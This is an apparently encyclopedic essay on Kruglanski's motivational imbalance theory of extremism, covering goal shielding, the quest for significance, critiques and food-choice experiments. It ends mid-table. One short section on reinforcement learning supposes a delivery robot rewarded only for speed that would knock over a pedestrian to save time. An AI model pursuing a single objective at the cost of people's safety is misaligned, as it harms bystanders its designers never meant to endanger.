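# The motivational imbalance theory of extremism, and whether it applies to AI systems

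## Extremism, basic needs and the origins of the theory

The social psychologist Arie Kruglanski, of the University of Maryland, developed motivational imbalance theory with a changing group of colleagues to explain extreme behaviour. It holds that in terrorists, self-starving dieters, addicts and saints alike, one need has grown so strong that the person's other needs no longer restrain their behaviour. One of its examples is Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple. Moskalenko and Kruglanski (2025), in *Living on the Edge*, describe his pursuit of perfect products as an obsession that alienated colleagues, strained his personal ties and arguably hastened his death, because he delayed medical treatment. They don't explain how delaying treatment served the products, so the case fits a bit loosely. But it illustrates the general pattern, in which a person neglects health and relationships for the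 sake of one end, and others may admire him for it.

### Two senses of "extreme"

Kruglanski (2018), in *Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession*, begins with two senses of "extreme". It can mean rare, as in the far ends of a statistical distribution, or intense, as in extreme hunger. The two aren't obviously connected, since plenty of rare behaviour is mild and nearly everyone has been intensely thirsty at some point. Kruglanski connects them through people's basic needs, which by definition cause distress when frustrated. Someone who lets one need crowd out the rest has to live with a good deal of distress, and most people won't do that for long, so lasting, intense single-mindedness is rare.

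Extreme behaviour is usually rare, but Kruglanski allows exceptions. He compares it to illness. Most people are more or less healthy most of the time, but a plague can make a whole population sick. Similarly, a war can draw most members of a society into violence for a common cause, making intense behaviour common. He also treats extremism as a matter of degree. Any strongly felt need briefly takes priority, but in milder cases the person's other needs still limit what they do.

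A year earlier, in 2017, *To the Fringe and Back*, by Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues, had defined extremism differently, as a wilful deviation from the norms of conduct in a given situation. The norm is whatever most people in that society would do in the same circumstances. The word "wilful" excludes foreigners who follow the customs of their home country and disabled people who cannot do what others do. The two definitions will usually classify the same people as extremists, but they differ on the wartime soldier. If nearly everyone enlists, the soldier is following the norm, so he is not an extremist under the 2017 definition, though he may well be one under the 2018 definition.

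The choice of definition also affects whether the theory can be tested. If extremism is defined as motivational imbalance, the claim that imbalance lies behind all extremism is true by definition, and no experiment could count against it. Under the 2017 definition, researchers can identify people who deviate from a norm and then check separately whether a single need dominates in them. They might find that some deviation comes from habit or from drifting along with friends.

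The step from "intense" to "rare" also needs evidence that people prefer balance. Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues cite findings that people like average stimuli better than extreme ones, and moderate traits better than very strong or very weak ones. These findings don't show that people want all their needs met. They add that extremism tends to be short-lived, though they also report that membership in militant far-right organisations lasts ten years on average, which is short only compared with a lifetime. Kruglanski gives more relevant evidence in the University of Maryland's *Understanding Extremism* (2025), where he cites research by a member of his team in 70 countries and says it shows that moderation promotes well-being.

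Neither definition depends on whether the conduct is good or bad. Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues count wing-suit flying, anorexic diets and the killing of innocents as extreme, but also the humanitarian work of Mother Teresa and Albert Schweitzer, because very few people would deny themselves as much. Extremism here is also a matter of degree. Helping in a soup kitchen is less extreme than giving one's whole life to the poor, since it leaves room for a career, comfort and friends. *The Call of the Wild*, a short statement of the theory in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, makes the stronger claim that the admired and feared cases share one psychological mechanism, where most people would assume two. A *Book Review* in *Perspectives on Terrorism* calls the latest version of the argument a "provocative reinterpretation".

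### Needs, goals, means and constraints

In the theory, a basic need is a biological or psychological requirement, such as food, safety or belonging, that causes distress when it isn't met. A goal is a specific end that serves a need, and a means is an action that serves the goal. In Kruglanski's examples, cooking ultimately serves the need for nutrition, rebellion against oppression the need for autonomy, and forming close relationships the need for relatedness.

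Suppose a hungry woman wants lunch. Lunch is her goal, and the possible means are cooking, buying a sandwich or stealing one. According to Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues, a goal forms when a person both values something and expects to be able to get it, and the goal then prompts the person to choose a means. They treat the ability to carry out the means as a separate matter, and it puts a practical limit on extremism. For example, a person with a passion for a dangerous sport but no talent for it may end up as an obsessive fan of a team.

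The hungry woman probably won't steal the sandwich, because she also cares what other people think of her. A limit that one need places on behaviour serving another is called a constraint. Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues give the example of a person who craves admiration. Heroism in battle might be the best way to get it, but concern for safety keeps most people from trying. A person is in motivational balance when all of their basic needs are active concerns and constrain one another. In motivational imbalance, one need dominates and the constraints set by the others weaken.

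People in balance have a reason to look for what Kruglanski calls multifinal means, actions that serve several goals at once, such as lunch with a friend, which provides both food and company. *The quest for multifinality in goal pursuit*, a dissertation that Kruglanski supervised, notes that such actions are likely to be only a subset of the actions that would serve any one goal. A person with several active goals therefore has fewer acceptable options than a person with one. Much of the theory depends on this point. Removing a concern never reduces the acceptable options, and it may add some that the concern had ruled out.

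Psychologists don't agree on which needs are basic. Kruglanski gives four lists:

- Abraham Maslow (1943): safety, love and belonging, esteem, and self-actualisation (becoming what one is fitted to be), on top of the needs of the body
- Edward Deci and Richard Ryan (2000): autonomy, competence and relatedness
- Susan Fiske (2010): belonging, understanding, control, enhancement and trust
- Tory Higgins (2012): value, truth and control

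The schools still use their own lists of basic needs. Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020), who work in Deci and Ryan's tradition, start from the three needs in Deci and Ryan's 2000 account. Kruglanski's response is that theorists classify the needs differently but agree that basic needs exist and that people suffer when they go unmet. That is probably enough to state the theory, but it is less adequate for deciding whether a particular person is out of balance. For example, a wing-suit flyer might have chosen the sport freely, be good at it and have close friends among the other flyers. She would then meet every need on Deci and Ryan's list while neglecting safety, which is on Maslow's. Kruglanski could answer that survival is a biological need whichever list one prefers, but other cases are harder, such as a hermit who says he is content.

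The most important need in the theory's account of violence is what Kruglanski calls the quest for significance, the desire to matter and to be respected. None of these lists names it, but he says it is implicit in Deci and Ryan's competence, Fiske's enhancement and Higgins's control. These are not obviously the same need, since a person can be very competent and get no respect at all. Maslow's esteem comes closest, but he divided it into two parts, one covering achievement and independence and the other covering reputation. The breadth of the concept helps Kruglanski unify the literature on terrorism. He traces vengeance, devotion to a leader and even fighters' salaries back to significance, since a fighter can use a salary to support a family and earn its gratitude. But this breadth also makes it difficult to name a motive that would not count as a desire for significance.

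### From Maslow to the books of 2025

The idea that one need can dominate a person long predates Kruglanski's work. In *A Theory of Human Motivation*, Maslow (1943) described a man in extreme and lasting hunger who thinks and dreams about food, imagines utopia as a place with plenty to eat, and dismisses freedom, love and philosophy as useless because they don't fill his stomach. Maslow thought the need for safety could dominate a person in much the same way. He also warned against treating such emergencies as typical. He wrote that most people in ordinary life are partly satisfied and partly unsatisfied in all their basic needs at the same time, which is close to what Kruglanski later called balance.

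The later theory departs from Maslow's ranking of needs, in which hunger and safety ordinarily come first and people pursue esteem only once those are fairly well satisfied. A suicide bomber who dies for honour reverses this order. Maslow knew about such reversals and listed martyrs among the exceptions. He explained them, at least in part, by early satisfaction: people whose needs were well met when they were young can better bear deprivation later. Kruglanski instead emphasises recent loss, describing the bomber as someone who has been humiliated and wants to matter again. Both explanations could be true, of different people or even of the same person, but researchers would need to examine different periods of a martyr's life to test them.

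Maslow described the takeover but said little about the mental process behind it. Laboratory research published in 2002 offered a possible explanation. In *A theory of goal-systems*, Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues (2002) took a cognitive approach to motivation, treating goals and means as ideas in a person's mind that a situation can activate or suppress. In the same year, Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski reported in *Forgetting all else* that an active goal to which a person is committed inhibits thoughts of competing goals. They called this goal shielding. Their subject was everyday self-regulation, and the extremism theory later extended the process from goals to needs.

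The theory's connection to terrorism began with *Fully Committed* (Kruglanski, Chen and colleagues, 2009), a paper on suicide bombers. Researchers had by then collected many disparate causes, including personal ones (trauma, humiliation and social exclusion), ideological ones (national liberation or the defence of a religion) and group pressure. Kruglanski and his co-authors proposed that all of these could be understood as attempts to gain, restore or avoid losing significance. In the University of Maryland's *Psychology Professor, Coauthor Explore 'The Quest for Significance'* (2025), Kruglanski says he feels the same motive at work in everyday life, when someone accepts a marriage proposal or offers a person a job.

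By 2017 the account of violence had become part of a wider theory. *To the Fringe and Back* treats violent extremism as a special case of extremism, in which significance is the dominant need and violence is the means. Other needs could dominate in other kinds of extremism. The 2018 paper named the state of imbalance "prepossession". The fullest academic statement followed in *On the psychology of extremism* (Kruglanski, Szumowska and colleagues, 2020), which *Psychological Review* published online that year and in print in 2021. It applies the model to extreme diets, extreme sports, infatuations and addictions as well as to violence, and claims support from research on animals as well as people.

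Kruglanski, Kopetz and Szumowska then edited *The Psychology of Extremism* (2022), which has eleven chapters by specialists on topics ranging from the brain mechanisms of "wanting" to greed, innovation, online jihadi recruitment and morally exceptional people. Two books for general readers came out in 2025. *Psychology of the Extreme*, by Kruglanski and Moskalenko, discusses destructive cases such as gambling and terrorism alongside successful scientists and artists, and uses biographies as its main illustrations. *The Quest for Significance*, which Kruglanski wrote with the journalist Dan Raviv, is about the need to matter and how societies might direct it.

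The theory's wording became looser over time. In the 2018 version, a need dominates, and the argument that extremism must be rare depends on this, because only a need causes distress when a person neglects it. By 2025, Moskalenko and Kruglanski describe extremism as giving one "concern or idea" priority over all others. A person can have a concern or an idea without being deprived of anything, and perhaps a machine could have one too.

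### Why the theory raises a question about AI

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system takes an action in, say, a game or a programming task, and a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward. Training then makes actions that led to higher reward more likely. Over many rounds this produces a policy, the learned rule by which the system chooses its actions. The designers choose the reward and can build several concerns into it, for instance by giving a delivery robot points for speed and subtracting points for collisions. In the standard set-up, the reward still combines these concerns into one number, and training adjusts the system to increase it.

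On Kruglanski's account, a person's need for safety limits their behaviour even if nobody builds it in. A concern that the designers leave out of the robot's reward does not limit its behaviour in this way. If they reward only speed, the reward does not discourage the robot from knocking over a pedestrian to save time. The result resembles motivational imbalance, because the robot pursues a single end and can use many means that other concerns would have ruled out.

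The robot may resemble Kruglanski's extremist only superficially, because the extremist suppresses other needs, while the robot may never have had any competing concerns to suppress. Reward is also a tool for shaping a policy, and the finished system doesn't necessarily want reward the way a starving man wants food. Many AI systems learn from large amounts of human writing before reinforcement learning begins, so they may start with something more like a mixture of human concerns. Training on one reward could then weaken those concerns, which would be a closer parallel to human extremism than the robot is.

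## How one need takes over, according to the theory

Whether training could produce something like human extremism in an AI system depends partly on how one need comes to dominate in a person. According to Kruglanski and his colleagues, a person starts with their needs in balance, and then either one need becomes much stronger or the others fade. Goal shielding then pushes the competing goals out of mind, and actions that those goals used to rule out become acceptable.

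### Balance and two ways of losing it

According to *The Call of the Wild*, a person can have several intense passions and still be in balance, as long as the passions limit one another. The psychologist Robert Vallerand, a co-author of the 2020 paper, calls this harmonious passion, meaning devotion to an activity that fits with the rest of a person's life, as opposed to obsessive passion, which conflicts with it. For example, a surgeon who loves her work and also badly wants to see her children would work long hours and still go home.

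The theory is less clear about how even the balance has to be. Kruglanski and colleagues wrote in the 2020 paper that people in balance attend to their needs "equitably", which sounds like giving each need equal attention. In 2018, Kruglanski had required only that every basic need remain an active concern. The weaker requirement is more plausible, since hardly anyone gives sleep and friendship the same attention.

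A person can lose this balance when deprivation or an incentive makes one need unusually strong. As an example of deprivation, *The Call of the Wild* mentions Mohammed Bouazizi, the Tunisian street vendor who killed himself in public after the police humiliated him. In the theory's terms, humiliation lowered his esteem below a tolerable level, and he wanted it back. An incentive can affect someone who wasn't short of esteem. For example, a person who sees a chance to save a child's life may want the esteem that a rescue would bring. So, according to the theory, someone can become an extremist without having suffered a loss.

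The other way one need can take over is for competing needs to fade. A need may fade for biological reasons, as the sex drive does with age, or because a person stops expecting to satisfy it. Someone who lives in seclusion, for example, may give up on company and devote himself to work. If a group persuades a recruit not to care about his own survival, he will be more willing to go on a suicide mission, even if his desire for honour hasn't grown. *The Call of the Wild* cites Lalande and colleagues (2017), who found that people whose needs went unmet elsewhere in life were more likely to be obsessive about a favourite activity. That finding is consistent with competing needs fading, but those people might equally have been using the activity to satisfy their unmet needs.

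The two routes also pull in opposite directions on one question. A lonely man is deprived of company, which should strengthen his need for it. If he has given up hope of finding any, the need should fade. Expectation seems to decide between the two, and Kruglanski, Chernikova and colleagues, in *On Motivational Readiness* (2014), offer a formula for its effect:

readiness = W^(1 + E)

W is how strongly a person wants something, and E is how likely they think they are to get it, from 0 to 1. If W is 4, readiness is 4 with no hope, 8 with even odds and 16 with certainty. Losing hope therefore lowers the lonely man's readiness to seek company but doesn't remove it, just as a prisoner may long for freedom with no prospect of escape. But a goal, unlike a want, requires some expectation of success, and this difference may reconcile the two routes. The man still wants company, but he no longer has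 the goal of finding any, so nothing stops him from working all night. He would presumably still be unhappy, which fits the claim that imbalance is hard to bear.

The formula is only a rough guide. Kruglanski and colleagues assume that a strong want with little hope produces more readiness than a weak want with much hope. But their formula gives a readiness of 8 for a want of 8 with no hope, and 9 for a want of 3 with certain success. If the want is below 1, more hope also reduces readiness.

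### How goal shielding keeps other needs out of mind

According to Kruglanski's 2018 account, two processes can keep a competing need out of mind. The first is selective attention: people can attend to only so much at once, so someone who listens closely to words in one ear will miss words in the other. This may be enough for minor concerns, but people tend to notice basic needs anyway. A man absorbed in intellectual work can forget his hunger until the pangs get bad enough. To keep working, he then has to use the second process, which is to push the thought of food away.

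Kruglanski calls this active inhibition and compares it to the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word. They are slower when the word "green" appears in blue ink, because they must hold back the urge to answer "green".

If one need dominates mainly through selective attention, the extremist hardly notices hunger or danger, but if it dominates mainly through inhibition, he notices them and has to fight them, which is tiring. Kruglanski writes that the dominated mind is "oblivious to all else", but also that extremism is stressful and that only people with extraordinary self-control can keep it up for long. Both descriptions could be true of one person, who might forget his other needs for an afternoon but still struggle with them over the years.

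According to the theory, extremism is rare and usually temporary because people's other needs continue to motivate them. But the theory also holds that extremists make terrible sacrifices because those other needs have been suppressed. The more completely shielding suppresses them, the less reason there is to expect extremism to be hard to sustain.

In an earlier paper, Kruglanski and his co-authors (2013) were more cautious about how often suppression happens. They wrote that self-preservation may take priority and lead people away from collective causes. Where the two goals conflict, an overriding commitment to one "may require suppression of the other". On this version, a person whose goals don't conflict doesn't need to suppress either one.

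Kruglanski and colleagues (2017) also expect personality to matter. People with a high need for cognitive closure, who settle on an available idea and avoid weighing alternatives, are more likely to stay committed to one goal at the expense of others. Impulsive people may begin something extreme but are unlikely to keep it up, which makes sense if keeping it up takes effort.

### What becomes acceptable, and what should follow

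Once shielding has weakened a person's other concerns, more actions become acceptable to them. People who are moderately hungry look for food that is both healthy and tasty, but in extreme hunger they may scavenge, steal or eat things that disgust them. Someone obsessively in love may give up work, health and savings for the person they love.

Kruglanski also applies the idea to a whole country. He suggests that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, much of the American public focused on security and gave less attention to human rights, which allowed interrogators to use torture at Guantanamo and Abu Ghraib. He gives no measure of the public's attention, so this is more of an illustration than a finding. The example also fits the theory loosely, since most of the people who tolerated torture did not carry it out.

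Having more acceptable options doesn't by itself make anyone choose an extreme one. A starving man with a full kitchen, for example, will probably cook rather than do something extreme to get food. The person also has to see the extreme action as a better way to meet the dominant need than the moderate ones. The theory explains that preference separately, attributing it in the case of violence to the person's ideology and companions.

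*The Call of the Wild* predicts that lasting imbalance will show up in thought, emotion and behaviour:

- People should think about the object of their desire constantly. Tennov (1979) reported that people in obsessive love may think about the other person for 85% to 100% of their waking hours.
- Their mood should depend on how the one pursuit is going. Verner-Filion and colleagues (2018) found that obsessively passionate golfers felt especially good after success and especially bad after failure.
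- They should do things that seriously harm their other needs. Some extreme dieters take up smoking to avoid eating. BASE jumpers, who parachute from buildings, bridges and cliffs, go without a second parachute.

*Ambition and extreme behavior* adds that neglecting other needs does damage over time, and cites a finding that people who reported more workaholism were less satisfied with family, friends and community. The predictions about mood are probably the most informative, because the theory could easily have been wrong about golfers' moods. Finding neglect among extremists adds little, since neglect of other needs is close to what the theory means by extremism. A correlation between obsession and mood still does not show that goal shielding causes either.

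### The return to balance and the role of ability

Most imbalances end on their own. People drop everything for an emergency, then go back to what they were doing. Kruglanski says that in other animals the dominant motive usually subsides once it is satisfied. He thinks people can stay out of balance for years because beliefs and groups keep the dominant need active.

The 2017 paper describes several ways a person can return to balance. The dominant need may weaken, as when a dieter marries and worries less about looking attractive. Another need may become stronger, as when an ambitious man learns that he has a life-threatening illness. Or the person may realise that the extreme means isn't working. This last case doesn't really restore balance, though, since a fighter who finds that his militia brings him no respect could look for it elsewhere just as single-mindedly.

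*The Call of the Wild* suggests preventing harmful extremism by strengthening the suppressed concerns or by offering a less harmful means to the same end. For admired causes, it suggests that organisers might instead promote imbalance by stressing one need and playing down the others. If prolonged imbalance is as distressing as Kruglanski says, this would harm the volunteers.

In the 2017 account, imbalance sets an upper limit on how extreme an action a person will take, and ability determines whether the person can reach that limit. Suppose extremity runs from 0 to 10. A woman who is willing to go as far as 8 but able to go only as far as 3 will stop at 3. Training that raises her ability to 6 lets her go to 6, with no change in her motivation. If she were willing to go only as far as 3, no amount of training would take her past 3.

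Ability includes both a person's belief that they can do something, which they need in order to start, and the actual capacity to finish it. That capacity includes skill, energy and, less obviously, a sense of entitlement, because people with power and status find it easier to break norms. The point about entitlement is a little at odds with the emphasis on humiliation, which usually lowers status. Kruglanski and colleagues cite experiments in which a sense of power made aggression more likely when it came with frustration, so perhaps the dangerous combination is feeling both powerful and slighted.

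Organisations can also change how much ability an attack requires. Al Qaeda at first chose targets such as the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, which took a lot of skill to attack. The Islamic State (ISIS) encouraged its followers to attack anyone, anywhere, with knives, hatchets or vehicles. This made many more people able to attack without making any of them more motivated. The number of attacks is therefore a poor measure of how many people have a motivational imbalance. Travel bans make it harder to take part, and can keep a fully committed volunteer at home.

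### Need, narrative and network

Kruglanski and his colleagues explain violence in particular by combining the quest for significance with two social influences. The need for significance can become dominant after a private humiliation, an insult to the person's group or an opportunity to become a hero. The 2017 paper mentions Palestinian women who volunteered for suicide missions after being stigmatized for infertility, divorce or an alleged affair. But people can also earn significance through science, business, extreme sports or missionary work, so the need alone doesn't explain why anyone would choose violence.

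According to the theory, a narrative, usually an ideology, presents violence as a way to matter. It sets out a grand cause, which keeps the quest for significance active. It also portrays violence as a legitimate means and identifies culprits who deserve it. Narratives can also encourage moderation. Kruglanski and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which moderate ideologies were associated with treating several values as about equally important, while one value dominated in extreme ideologies.

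By dehumanising the enemy, the narrative also weakens a person's empathy for victims, which Kruglanski and colleagues call another important constraint on violence. Empathy is a significant addition to the theory because constraints in the basic model come from a person's own needs, and concern for strangers isn't on any of the standard lists of needs. *Significance loss brings to extreme self-care related behaviors* summarises the model as saying that constraints stop people from harming themselves or others to reach their goals, but it's not obvious which need protects other people. It might be belonging, since people who hurt others tend to lose friends. In a militant group, however, hurting the enemy wins friends, so a recruit could have all his needs in balance and none of them would give him a reason not to kill. Empathy would give him one, but only if it counts as a constraint in its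 own right.

The network consists of the friends, relatives and comrades whose opinions matter to the person. They make the narrative credible and reward people who act on it. Kruglanski describes the reasoning as a simple rule: if a trusted leader says violence for the cause brings significance, it does. When the group celebrates earlier attackers, the person takes this as further evidence that violence brings significance.

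Some killers, such as Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, and Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, had no such group and built their own justifications. Kruglanski and colleagues reply that people who are very confident in their own judgement don't need others to confirm it, and that online contacts can replace a physical group. *The 3T model of military veteran radicalization and extremism* therefore treats the narrative as necessary, along with the quest for significance, and the network as typical but not necessary.

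Ellenberg (2025), in a dissertation that Kruglanski supervised, argues that narrative and network are separate concepts but "operationally inextricable". She combines them into a "socio-ideology", a narrative shared by a network that the person belongs to and refers to. Combining them is probably realistic, since most people encounter an ideology through other people. But it makes loners harder to explain, because someone like Breivik would need some kind of network, perhaps only an imagined audience.

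### A strong preference or complete shielding

The theory's claim that one need dominates could mean that this need is much more important than the others, or that it is the only one that affects behaviour. An example with made-up numbers shows the difference. Suppose an activist is choosing between ordinary campaigning and a dangerous protest, which affect three of her needs as follows.

| Action | Significance | Safety | Relatedness |
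|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning | +3 | 0 | +1 |
| Dangerous protest | +8 | −6 | −4 |

She multiplies each score by the weight she gives to that need, adds up the results and chooses the action with the higher total.

| Weights for significance, safety and relatedness | Campaigning | Protest | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 4 | −2 | Campaigning |
| 3, 1, 1 | 10 | 14 | Protest |
| 3, 1, 1, with the safety cost raised to −12 | 10 | 8 | Campaigning |
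| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 8 | Protest |

With equal weights she campaigns. If the weight on significance rises while the others stay at 1, she switches to the protest once that weight passes 2.2. At a weight of 3 she chooses the protest, but she goes back to campaigning if the protest's safety score falls below −10. This is a strong preference. With a weight of 1 on significance and 0 on the other two needs, the protest scores 8 however dangerous it is, so no amount of danger would make her go back to campaigning. This is complete shielding. Someone who saw her only at the original protest couldn't tell whether she had a strong preference or complete shielding.

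The obvious test is to make the protest more dangerous, keep its significance the same, and see whether she ever backs out. This works in the example, but only at a level of danger no researcher could offer her. With weights of 3, 0.1 and 0.1, she would back out only when the safety cost passed −145. At every level of risk researchers could study, she would look completely shielded.

A better test would offer her a safer version of the same protest that brought equal significance. If she gives safety any weight, she'll take the safer version. Otherwise she'll be indifferent, and she won't accept even a small inconvenience to get it. Keeping the significance equal is difficult because people often admire a protester for the danger she faces. A would-be martyr may be afraid and still turn down a safer option because it brings less honour.

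Researchers also can't tell from her choices which route she took to imbalance. Weights of 3, 1 and 1 lead to the same decisions as weights of 1, ⅓ and ⅓, because every total is divided by three. In the first case her need for significance has grown, and in the second her other needs have faded. Researchers would have to measure the competing concerns directly. They might test whether she has become careless about safety in matters unrelated to the cause, for example by asking how much she would pay for a bicycle helmet. In the laboratory, researchers measure how quickly thoughts of a competing goal come to mind.

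Kruglanski and his colleagues have described both kinds of dominance. Kruglanski's view that extremism is a matter of degree fits a strong preference. But the 2017 paper says that once an ideology has awakened the quest for significance, the costs become irrelevant, which means they have a weight of zero. The strong preference is easier to believe, because the same paper says that fear or homesickness sometimes leads extremists to quit. That would be hard to explain if safety and family counted for nothing.

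### Is the explanation circular?

A critic could say that the theory is circular. When a man blows himself up for a cause, a researcher concludes that his need for significance had become dominant, and cites as evidence that he gave up his life for the cause. Defining extremism as a departure from social norms doesn't solve this problem, because researchers still need some evidence of dominance apart from the extreme act.

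Researchers can create or measure the imbalance before they look for the behaviour, so they don't have to infer one from the other. Köpetz and colleagues (2011) first strengthened students' commitment to enjoying food and then asked what they might have for lunch. Researchers can also measure a person's general tendency towards imbalance. Szumowska, Kruglanski and Kopetz (2023), in *Extremism and the Extreme Personality*, say that some people are more prone to it than others and cite evidence that this trait predicts extremism in thought, emotion and behaviour. Petrova (2026) reported on research that links the trait to a very strong need to earn social worth together with a belief that one's own group is superior.

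A personality measure only helps if its questions differ enough from the behaviour it predicts. If people are asked whether they sacrifice everything for one pursuit, their answers will of course predict whether they make sacrifices.

The reply is weaker for actual terrorists, whom researchers usually study after they have turned to violence. Researchers can look for a personal humiliation, an insult to the group, a chance of glory, or the loss of other things to live for, and most people's lives contain at least one of these. If a humiliated man stays peaceful, researchers can attribute that to his lack of a violent narrative or of the ability to act. These extra conditions are reasonable, but unless researchers measure them separately, the theory can fit any outcome.

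Kruglanski makes the problem worse by arguing that people are often unaware of their quest for significance. He and two colleagues interviewed German neo-Nazis about what had drawn them to the movement. Fewer than half of the explanations mentioned significance, while nearly 80% mentioned the ideology or the support of other members. Kruglanski thinks the interviewees named the means and overlooked the goal behind them. He may be right, since saying that you joined a movement to feel important sounds vain. But he would presumably have counted frequent mentions of significance as support for the theory, so he can't fairly treat infrequent mentions as neutral. The circularity objection therefore fails against the experiments, but it is a serious one against case studies in which the act is the main evidence for the motive.

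### Gandhi and bin Laden

The other objection is that the theory is too broad. It explains Gandhi and Osama bin Laden, the founder of Al Qaeda, by the same mechanism, but most people want to understand why one preached non-violence and the other organised mass murder. Borealis Threat and Risk's *Is a ‘search for meaning’ the key to terrorism?* makes a related objection about terrorists alone. It says that the right answer to the question "why?" is "it depends", and that there are too many pathways into terrorism for any single cause to explain.

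Moskalenko and Kruglanski reply that whether extremism ends in greatness or catastrophe depends less on "the psychological engine" than on the direction it takes. Similarly, *Significance-Quest Theory* (Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues, 2022) holds that the need for significance is universal, while the means of satisfying it depend on a person's society and its values. So the theory attributes the difference between the two men to their narratives and networks.

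The claim that violent and saintly extremists share a mechanism can also be tested. If they have the same kind of motivation, it should sometimes be possible to redirect a violent extremist towards a peaceful cause without making him any less single-minded. If their motives differ in kind, this should rarely work.

Gandhi is still an awkward case for the theory. A dominant need is supposed to free a person to use whatever means seem effective. Gandhi gave up comfort and risked his life in fasts, but he refused to use violence, so one constraint remained while others weakened. A defender of the theory could say that non-violence was part of what made his life significant to him, so violence would not have served his dominant need. That seems plausible, but it means that the theory can't predict what Gandhi would do until someone has described his values in detail, and those values then explain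 most of his behaviour. A need that everyone has also can't explain why these two men became extremists and their neighbours didn't, unless researchers can show that it was stronger in them or that their other needs were weaker. The theory is more useful for explaining how someone could make such large personal sacrifices than for explaining which cause they would make them for.

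## Laboratory experiments on goals that suppress other goals

Psychologists have tested the theory's claims that a dominant goal suppresses competing goals and that people then accept actions those goals had ruled out. Most participants were university students with ordinary goals such as eating lunch or staying healthy. No participant did anything extreme, so the results are evidence about the proposed mental process rather than about extremism itself.

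### How reaction times show that a goal is out of mind

Researchers study suppressed thoughts by measuring accessibility, meaning how easily an idea comes to mind, because asking people which thoughts they are suppressing brings those thoughts back. In a lexical decision task, letters appear on a screen and the participant presses one key if they form a word and another if they don't. People recognise a word faster when they already have something related in mind. Just before the letters appear, the computer can flash another word, called a prime, too briefly for the participant to consciously read it.

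Suppose a student wants to do well in an exam and also to exercise. If she recognises the word "gym" more slowly after the prime "exam" than after a neutral prime such as "chair", researchers infer that thinking about the exam has inhibited thoughts of exercise. The delays are usually a few hundredths of a second.

The six studies in *Forgetting all else* found consistent evidence that people inhibit alternative goals while pursuing a focal goal. The strength of this inhibition was affected by their commitment to the focal goal, anxiety, depression, need for cognitive closure and general tenacity in pursuing goals. *Suicide Prevention Measures at High-Risk Locations*, which applies goal shielding to people in crisis, says research suggests that people may inhibit alternative goals more when they are anxious or under acute social stress. If so, a humiliation could contribute to imbalance both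 by strengthening the need for significance and by making the person more likely to shut out other goals.

Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski also found that people inhibited an alternative goal more when it served the same overall purpose as the focal goal, and less when it would help them achieve the focal goal. For example, someone who has decided to get fit by running has little use for swimming, and thinking about it might only tempt them to switch, whereas sleeping well would help them run.

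The first of these findings fits the extremism theory a little awkwardly. According to the theory, the goal of significance suppresses goals that serve other purposes, such as safety and family life, but the 2002 studies found weaker inhibition of such goals. The studies would more naturally explain why a militant stops thinking about other ways to matter, such as a career or peaceful politics. That would still be useful, since the theory has to explain why someone who wants significance doesn't get it by safer means, but it alone wouldn't explain why he no longer fears death.

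Shah and his colleagues also found that shielding helped people pursue and attain their goals. Most people probably shield goals many times a day, for instance when they ignore their phones to finish some work. An extremist would therefore have to shield more strongly, for longer, or against more important concerns than other people do.

### Hungry students and fattening food

In *The multifinality constraints effect*, Köpetz, Faber and colleagues (2011) tested the second step, in which more actions become acceptable as competing goals weaken. In five experiments, they examined how other goals narrow a person's options and what happens when commitment to one goal removes that limit.

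In the third experiment, the students cared equally about enjoying food and controlling their weight. Some of them did an exercise called mental contrasting, in which they considered how much they valued enjoying food and what stood in the way. This increased their commitment to enjoying food. When the researchers asked what they might have for lunch, these students listed more foods than the control group did. Kruglanski reports that the additional foods were tastier and more fattening. A fourth experiment used word primes instead of mental contrasting and got the same result.

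The final experiment added a test of whether students listed more fattening foods because they had inhibited the goal of dieting. Catalina Köpetz's 2007 dissertation, *The quest for multifinality in goal pursuit*, describes a test of this kind. She recruited 61 psychology students at the University of Maryland and kept the 43 who watched their weight and hadn't yet had lunch. In what she presented as an attention test, 19 students saw mostly words about eating, such as "lunch" and "food", and 24 saw words such as "chair" and "table". Each student then chose the foods they wanted at that moment from a list of ten healthy foods, such as salad, and ten tasty but unhealthy ones, such as pizza. At the end, Köpetz measured how quickly the students recognised words about dieting.

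| Average result | Students who saw eating words | Students who saw neutral words |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy foods chosen | 3.73 | 3.54 |
| Unhealthy foods chosen | 3.68 | 1.79 |
| Time to recognise diet words after an eating prime | 628 ms | 554 ms |
| Time to recognise diet words after a neutral prime | 569 ms | 594 ms |

The students who saw eating words chose about two more foods, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a medium to large effect. Nearly all of the difference came from the unhealthy foods, as the theory predicts, because a diet rules out pizza but not salad. If the words had increased appetite for everything, the students would probably have chosen more salad too.

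The reaction times also fit. Among the students who had seen eating words, an eating prime delayed recognition of diet words by 59 milliseconds. In the other group, the difference was in the opposite direction and was not statistically significant.

Köpetz then tested for mediation, which means asking whether one variable affects another by way of a third. In this case, commitment to eating should inhibit the dieting goal, and the inhibition should lead students to accept more foods. Her analysis had three parts:

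- Seeing the eating words predicted choosing more foods, with a standardised coefficient of 0.34.
- Seeing the eating words predicted slower recognition of diet words (0.46), and slower recognition predicted choosing more foods (0.55).
- Once she took recognition speed into account, the coefficient for the eating words fell from 0.34 to 0.17 and was no longer statistically significant.

This pattern suggests that inhibiting the dieting goal accounts for much of the effect. The test of the whole path gave a Z of 1.91, which Köpetz reports as p = .05. The usual two-sided p-value for that Z is about .056, just above the conventional .05 threshold.

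The order of the tasks is a bigger problem, because the students chose their foods before they took the reaction-time test. A student who has just chosen a burger and fries may avoid thinking about her diet out of guilt, in which case the choice would have caused the inhibition. The mediation analysis can't distinguish this from Köpetz's explanation. The eating words also had only a small effect on reported hunger (the two groups averaged 5.96 and 5.36 on a ten-point scale), so they may have affected the choice of food more directly.

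An earlier experiment in the dissertation examined when people look for multifinal means, which are actions that serve several goals at once. Köpetz gave 104 students a list of 30 healthy activities, such as sleeping well and going to the gym, and asked which ones they were doing or planned to do. While they answered, the computer flashed words about an alternative goal or, in the control group, neutral words. The alternative goals differed in how many of the healthy activities would also serve them.

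| Alternative goal | Healthy activities that also served it | Activities chosen |
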